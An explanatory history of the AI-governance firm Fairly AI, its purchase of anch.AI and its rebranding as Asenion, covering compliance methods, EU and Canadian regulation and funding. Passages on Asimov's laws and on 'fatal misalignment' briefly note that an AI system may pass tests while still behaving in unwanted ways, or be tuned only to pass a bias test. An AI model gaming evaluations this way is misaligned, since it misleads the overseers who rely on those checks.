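Lee-Madan knew that people might see a compliance company as another obstacle to AI progress. "We are not here to stop or slow down innovation," she told BetaKit. She argued that AI was "outpacing risk and compliance", and that organisations would adopt it more widely if they had a way to make it safe. She said that various bodies had published more than 3,000 AI guideline principles since 2017, which would be too many for a compliance officer to work through by hand.

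Whether she was right depends on how much review the customer already did. A bank that spends months reviewing each model could save time by automating the tests and paperwork. A start-up with no review process would have extra work before release, but it might still benefit if a large buyer demanded proof that its product was safe, because the records would help close the sale. The founders' reply is therefore strongest for the large enterprises that the company was turning away from. For small companies, its strength depends on who their customers are.

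Neither founder offered figures. Van Bruwaene writes in his post that governance helps companies bring AI products to market "faster and with confidence", but he doesn't compare release times with and without the software or give an example of a sale that depended on it. The problem does seem real. Red Hat, a large software company, made the same complaint in 2026, saying that manual checks lead to slow approvals and a disconnected audit trail, though it was also promoting a remedy, its new open-source tool for testing AI agents.

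In 2023 Canada's Parliament was considering a law that could have made the checks compulsory for many customers. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, would have required organisations to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm and bias from "high-impact" AI systems. These requirements closely matched what Fairly AI sold.

That November, Fairly AI was one of 30 members of a new council on AI at the Canadian Chamber of Commerce, alongside Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Scotiabank. The council lobbied mainly on the act, according to the chamber's *The Future of AI Council Launches As AI Comes Under Global Scrutiny* (2023). The announcement doesn't include Fairly AI's own position on the act, and a council with so many large AI developers may not have shared the company's interest in strict rules. The act failed to pass before the 2025 election, which left Canada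 with what the *Essex Artificial Intelligence Policy Observatory for the World of Work* calls "a significant regulatory gap".

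## The purchase of anch.AI and the company as Asenion, 2025 to 2026

Canada's AI bill had failed, but the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, had been in force since August 2024. In 2025 Fairly AI moved towards the European market by buying anch.AI, a Stockholm company that assessed the ethical and legal risks of its customers' AI.

The announcement is undated, but the deal became public in the second quarter of 2025, most likely in May or June. *ENTERPRISE 5.0* (2025), the newsletter of the investor Benhamou Global Ventures, lists the deal among that quarter's events. On the firm's website, the announcement appears between an item dated 29 April and one about an event on 23 June.

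The companies' announcement did not include the price, whether Fairly AI paid in cash or shares, how much of the merged company anch.AI's owners received, or how many of anch.AI's staff stayed. Shares seem more likely than cash because Fairly AI had probably raised only about US$1.7 million by 2023, while anch.AI had raised $2.1 million in a single seed round, according to FinSMEs' *anch.AI Raises $2.1M in Seed Funding*. Benhamou Global Ventures led that round, so it probably owns part of Asenion if the payment was in shares.

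### anch.AI's method

Anna Felländer, the economist who founded anch.AI, worked at Sweden's Finance Ministry and in the Prime Minister's Office during the 2008 financial crisis. She later became chief economist at Swedbank, a large retail bank. In 2016 she began research on responsible AI at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, according to Women in Tech's *Anna Felländer*. Her company started as a research and consulting group and had more than 20 customers by its seed round.

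*Achieving a Data-Driven Risk Assessment Methodology for Ethical AI* (Felländer, Rebane and colleagues, 2022) describes how anch.AI worked. All five authors were affiliated with the company, so the paper is its makers' account and not an outside test. Starting in 2018, they developed the method through discussions with experts from 18 organisations, including Google Sweden, Human Rights Watch and the Swedish Tax Agency.

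An assessment covers one use of AI in one organisation. It looks for eight kinds of harm:

- intrusion into privacy
- discrimination
- manipulation of people's choices
- social exclusion
- physical harm
- leaks of information
- misinformation
- loss of access to public services

The method traces these harms to four causes, which the paper calls "pitfalls": misuse or overuse of data, the creator's bias, immature data or AI, and biased data. It also checks for four "fundamentals" that should prevent them, namely accountability, governance, explainability and transparency.

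The organisation's own staff supply most of the evidence. Workshops and short surveys establish what the system does. Staff then answer more than 150 questions, divided among eight roles that include engineers, lawyers, human resources and the "business owner", the manager whose department uses the system. The possible answers are "yes", "in-progress", "not sure" and "no". Each question belongs to one pitfall and one fundamental, so the answers show where the organisation is weak. anch.AI could also compare the answers with the organisation's stated AI principles to find any it was not following.

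A group from several departments then uses the profile to write risk scenarios. They judge how likely and how severe each one is, without using a formula, and place it on a heat map. They then choose remedies for the serious risks, name someone responsible for each and consult the people affected. Later, staff answer the questionnaire again to see whether anything has improved.

### What questionnaires and tests each miss

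Felländer and colleagues report two trials. In one, a deep learning model used 64 facts about each job seeker to predict how far that person was from the labour market, and a set of rules sorted people into three categories. There were early concerns about discrimination against groups such as foreign-born women. The assessment found nine likely scenarios that could cause severe harm. The organisation then redesigned the case workers' screen, wrote down the model's purpose and added explanations of its outputs.

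The paper doesn't report whether the model treated foreign-born women worse, before or after these changes. The method alone could not have shown this, because it involves no direct analysis of training data or a model's performance. Fairly AI's bias tests were designed to measure that kind of thing.

Those tests would have been useless in the other trial, a plan to detect tax fraud on online marketplaces, because no system existed yet. The questionnaire still showed that nobody was accountable for ethical risks and that the organisation had no way to monitor an AI system. A year later, the organisation had a policy on ethical AI and planned to set up a steering committee.

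Questionnaires can also cover matters outside the software. For example, the business owner answers whether the organisation could shut down a malfunctioning system before it hurt anyone. The leak test on the insurer's chatbot would not show whether anyone at the insurer knew how to switch it off.

The weakness of a questionnaire is that people report on themselves. Another question asks engineers whether they have tested a model's results for fairness across groups. The bank with the car-loan model could truthfully answer "yes", even though its test had produced a ratio of 0.70. People also misread questions. anch.AI used to ask whether an organisation had an automated process for checking its data, to find cases where no human was involved. Respondents didn't understand this purpose, and the company reworded the question. Felländer and colleagues recommend having the answers independently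 reviewed or having several people answer the same questions.

The two approaches could work well together. An engineer's "yes" could require a stored test result as proof, and a failed test could prompt questions about who approved the system. Benhamou Global Ventures' copy of the announcement includes a promise to combine anch.AI's framework with Fairly AI's testing agents, but doesn't specify whether they are linked in this way.

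Even together, they would miss a harm that nobody had thought to ask about or test for. AI agents add another difficulty because they may make thousands of decisions a day. Deloitte's *The role of assurance in an agentic ecosystem* argues that one-off tests of such systems give only limited confidence and that evidence from interviews counts for much less. Continuous monitoring, which Fairly AI already offered, partly addresses this difficulty.

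The method also takes a lot of staff time. Felländer and colleagues think it suits organisations that already have some experience with AI, and they refer those with fewer resources to a free online version that lacks part of the consultation stage. The method is an awkward fit for Van Bruwaene's plan to serve smaller customers, because a start-up of ten people can't easily fill eight roles.

### The new name and the "fatal misalignment"

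The name Asenion, which the company had used for its compliance agent since 2023, refers to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. In Asimov's stories, a robot may not harm a human, must obey orders unless they would cause such harm, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other laws. In many of the plots, robots keep the laws and still do something nobody wanted. A company that turns written policies into tests runs a similar risk, because an AI system could pass the tests and still behave in ways nobody wanted.

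Van Bruwaene remained chief executive after the purchase. Lee-Madan, previously chief operating officer, became head of strategic partnerships, and Felländer became president of the European business. All three now used the title "co-founder", although Felländer had founded anch.AI and had no known part in starting Fairly AI.

In the announcement, Van Bruwaene said the company's mission was "to make good AI universal" and that there was "a fatal misalignment between how engineers optimize AI and what matters to humans". AI safety researchers usually use "misalignment" for a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. He seems to mean the more ordinary problem that engineers train a model to do well on a measurable target that leaves out much of what people care about. The car-loan model may predict defaults well, as its engineers wanted, and still treat applicants unfairly. He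 didn't explain why he considers the gap "fatal".

A compliance platform can help with part of this by making a company write down what matters, test for it and hold back a model that fails. It doesn't directly change what engineers optimise, although engineers who know that a model must pass a bias test will probably start working towards that test. This could make the model fairer, or only better at passing the test. The platform also can't settle disagreements about what matters.

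Felländer has a different diagnosis. She said in Hyperight's *Leading the Human-Centric Shift* that she came to the subject through economics, seeing AI's ethical risks as a "negative externality", a cost that falls on people outside the business. She calls it "AI pollution" and blames large technology companies for not taking responsibility for it. Van Bruwaene made a similar point to Blakey about banks and the profit motive.

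### Testing the launch claims

Lee-Madan said in the announcement that with Asenion, companies could get "up to 45%" more AI models into production. A footnote credits the figure to a Gartner study of governance for generative AI, without a title or date. The figure doesn't measure the effect of Asenion's product, and "up to" makes it a maximum, not an average. Governance also may not have caused the difference, since companies that are good at launching AI may be more likely to have a governance programme.

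According to the announcement, the two firms had also assessed a combined total of over 300 enterprise models for ethical and legal risks, but it does not break the total down by firm. Models that went through anch.AI's questionnaire may never have gone through any of Fairly AI's tests. The total is evidence of experience, but it does not show how often the assessments found a real problem or missed one.

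The announcement credits Fairly AI with a "unique LLM" (large language model) for compliance with the EU AI Act, an American risk framework and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The company evidently used a language model for at least some of its compliance work, but it has not published how it built the model or how accurate the model is.

Fredrik Heintz, a computer science professor at Linköping University, is the only person quoted from outside the two companies' management. He said he was "thrilled" to see two leading platforms merge, but his praise isn't independent, because he co-wrote the 2022 paper and had been part of anch.AI's research from the start.

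### The fast track and the moving deadline

The companies called their combined product a "reliable fast-track to the EU AI Act". They warned of fines of 7% of global revenue and, without giving a source, said more than €40 billion was at stake in total. The Act allows fines of up to 7% only for banned uses of AI. Most customers would need help with the duties on high-risk systems, where the maximum fine is 3%.

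anch.AI had made bold promises about the Act before. Its sales slides, *Innovation humans can trust* (2024), offered product teams validation that their AI complied with it. The slides link to the 2022 paper, in which Felländer and colleagues state that the method does not by itself provide a full compliance assessment. anch.AI may have added such checks later, and Fairly AI's tests would fill some of the gap.

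When the purchase took place, the Act's duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply from August 2026. In 2026 the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. They now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *brAInfood*, a guide by Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij, a Belgian centre on data and society. The date for AI covered by Annex I, in products that already have their own EU safety rules, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

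A European bank with a car-loan model therefore has sixteen more months to comply, and less reason to pay for faster compliance. By Van Bruwaene's reasoning about regulation, the delay should reduce demand for now. Other changes may also hurt sales. Employers now only have to support their staff in learning about AI, rather than guarantee that they understand it well enough, and some relief for small firms now extends to somewhat larger ones.

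Two of the amendments could help Asenion. Companies may now use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and reduce bias in any AI system, not just high-risk ones. They must have safeguards and show that other methods, including synthetic data, would not work. This eases the old problem of testing for bias without the necessary data and could make Fairly AI's escrow service for such data more useful.

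The other is a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that can generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It also covers a general-purpose system if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Providers will want evidence that their safeguards work, and testing companies sell that kind of evidence.

Bartoletti (2026) argues in *The AI Act's longer runway is an opportunity to build governance* that companies should build governance that outlasts the shifting deadlines. The advice is sensible, but many companies will probably wait. Asenion has published no sales figures that would show whether its customers have waited.

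### Federal money for a security tool

Fairly AI was also developing a product that depended less on European law. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* lists a $300,000 agreement with the company to bring its "Security for AI" testing tool to market. The tool uses AI to look for vulnerabilities in customers' systems. The insurer's test for chatbot leaks is an example of what such a tool might do. The project runs from 6 January 2025, before the anch.AI purchase, to 30 June 2027. The record lists the money as a contribution but doesn't show whether the company must repay it.

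The government announced the money almost a year after the project's start date. The Government of Canada (2025) listed the recipient as "Fairly AI (o/a Asenion)", where "o/a" means "operating as", so the company had changed its trading name but not its legal one. The announcement describes the tool as being for financial services and healthcare, so banks were again among the intended customers.

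The award was the smallest of the twenty announced that day. Armilla AI, a Toronto company, received $1.6 million for a similar set of security tests, which gives it far more public money to spend on a competing tool. The amounts may reflect what each company applied for, so they are weak evidence of how officials rated the two products.

### Asenion in 2026

Asenion was still a small company in 2026. Populer's *Asenion (formerly Fairly AI + anch.AI)*, a copy of the company's own profile, lists 11 to 50 employees. Asenion's product covers predictive models, generative AI and AI agents. PeerSpot, a software review site, lists it as "Asenion AI Governance Accelerator" and gives finance, healthcare and manufacturing as its main markets. Neither source names a customer.

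Benhamou Global Ventures, probably a shareholder in Asenion, was the company's most visible supporter. The firm's newsletter *ENTERPRISE 5.0* (2026) includes Asenion in a start-up showcase at an AI summit. It also reports that the firm had joined a $30 million investment in Fiddler AI, which sells software for monitoring and securing AI. Fiddler's market overlaps with Asenion's, and the round was more than seventeen times what Fairly AI had probably raised by 2023.

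In May, Felländer also became head of the European branch of the Ethical AI Governance Group, which develops guidance and executive courses on AI (EAIGG, 2026). The group's founder, Anik Bose, is a managing partner of Benhamou Global Ventures (INSEAD, *Anik Bose*). The post gives Felländer access to a network of more than 5,500 AI practitioners, according to INSEAD, but it is not an outside endorsement of Asenion, because the investor behind her old company also runs the group.

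In 2026, Gartner published its first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms, a chart that places suppliers by their ability to execute and the completeness of their vision. Iyer (2026) announced his own company's placing in June, in *OneTrust Debuts as a Visionary in the 2026 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™*. OneTrust's *Manage AI Risk* describes the chart as having IBM in the lead and also including ServiceNow, Credo AI and the Finnish company Saidot. Asenion does not appear to be on it. Gartner usually sets entry requirements for these charts, which can include revenue or customer numbers, so it may have left Asenion out because of its size, without assessing its product.

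Van Bruwaene was probably still chief executive in December 2026, but the latest firm evidence is the 2025 purchase announcement. Descriptions of Asenion from 2026 don't name its chief executive or mention a successor. Felländer was the one speaking in public that year. She announced the governance group's expansion in a keynote at a technology conference in Stockholm, and the organisers' press release called her "co-founder of Asenion".
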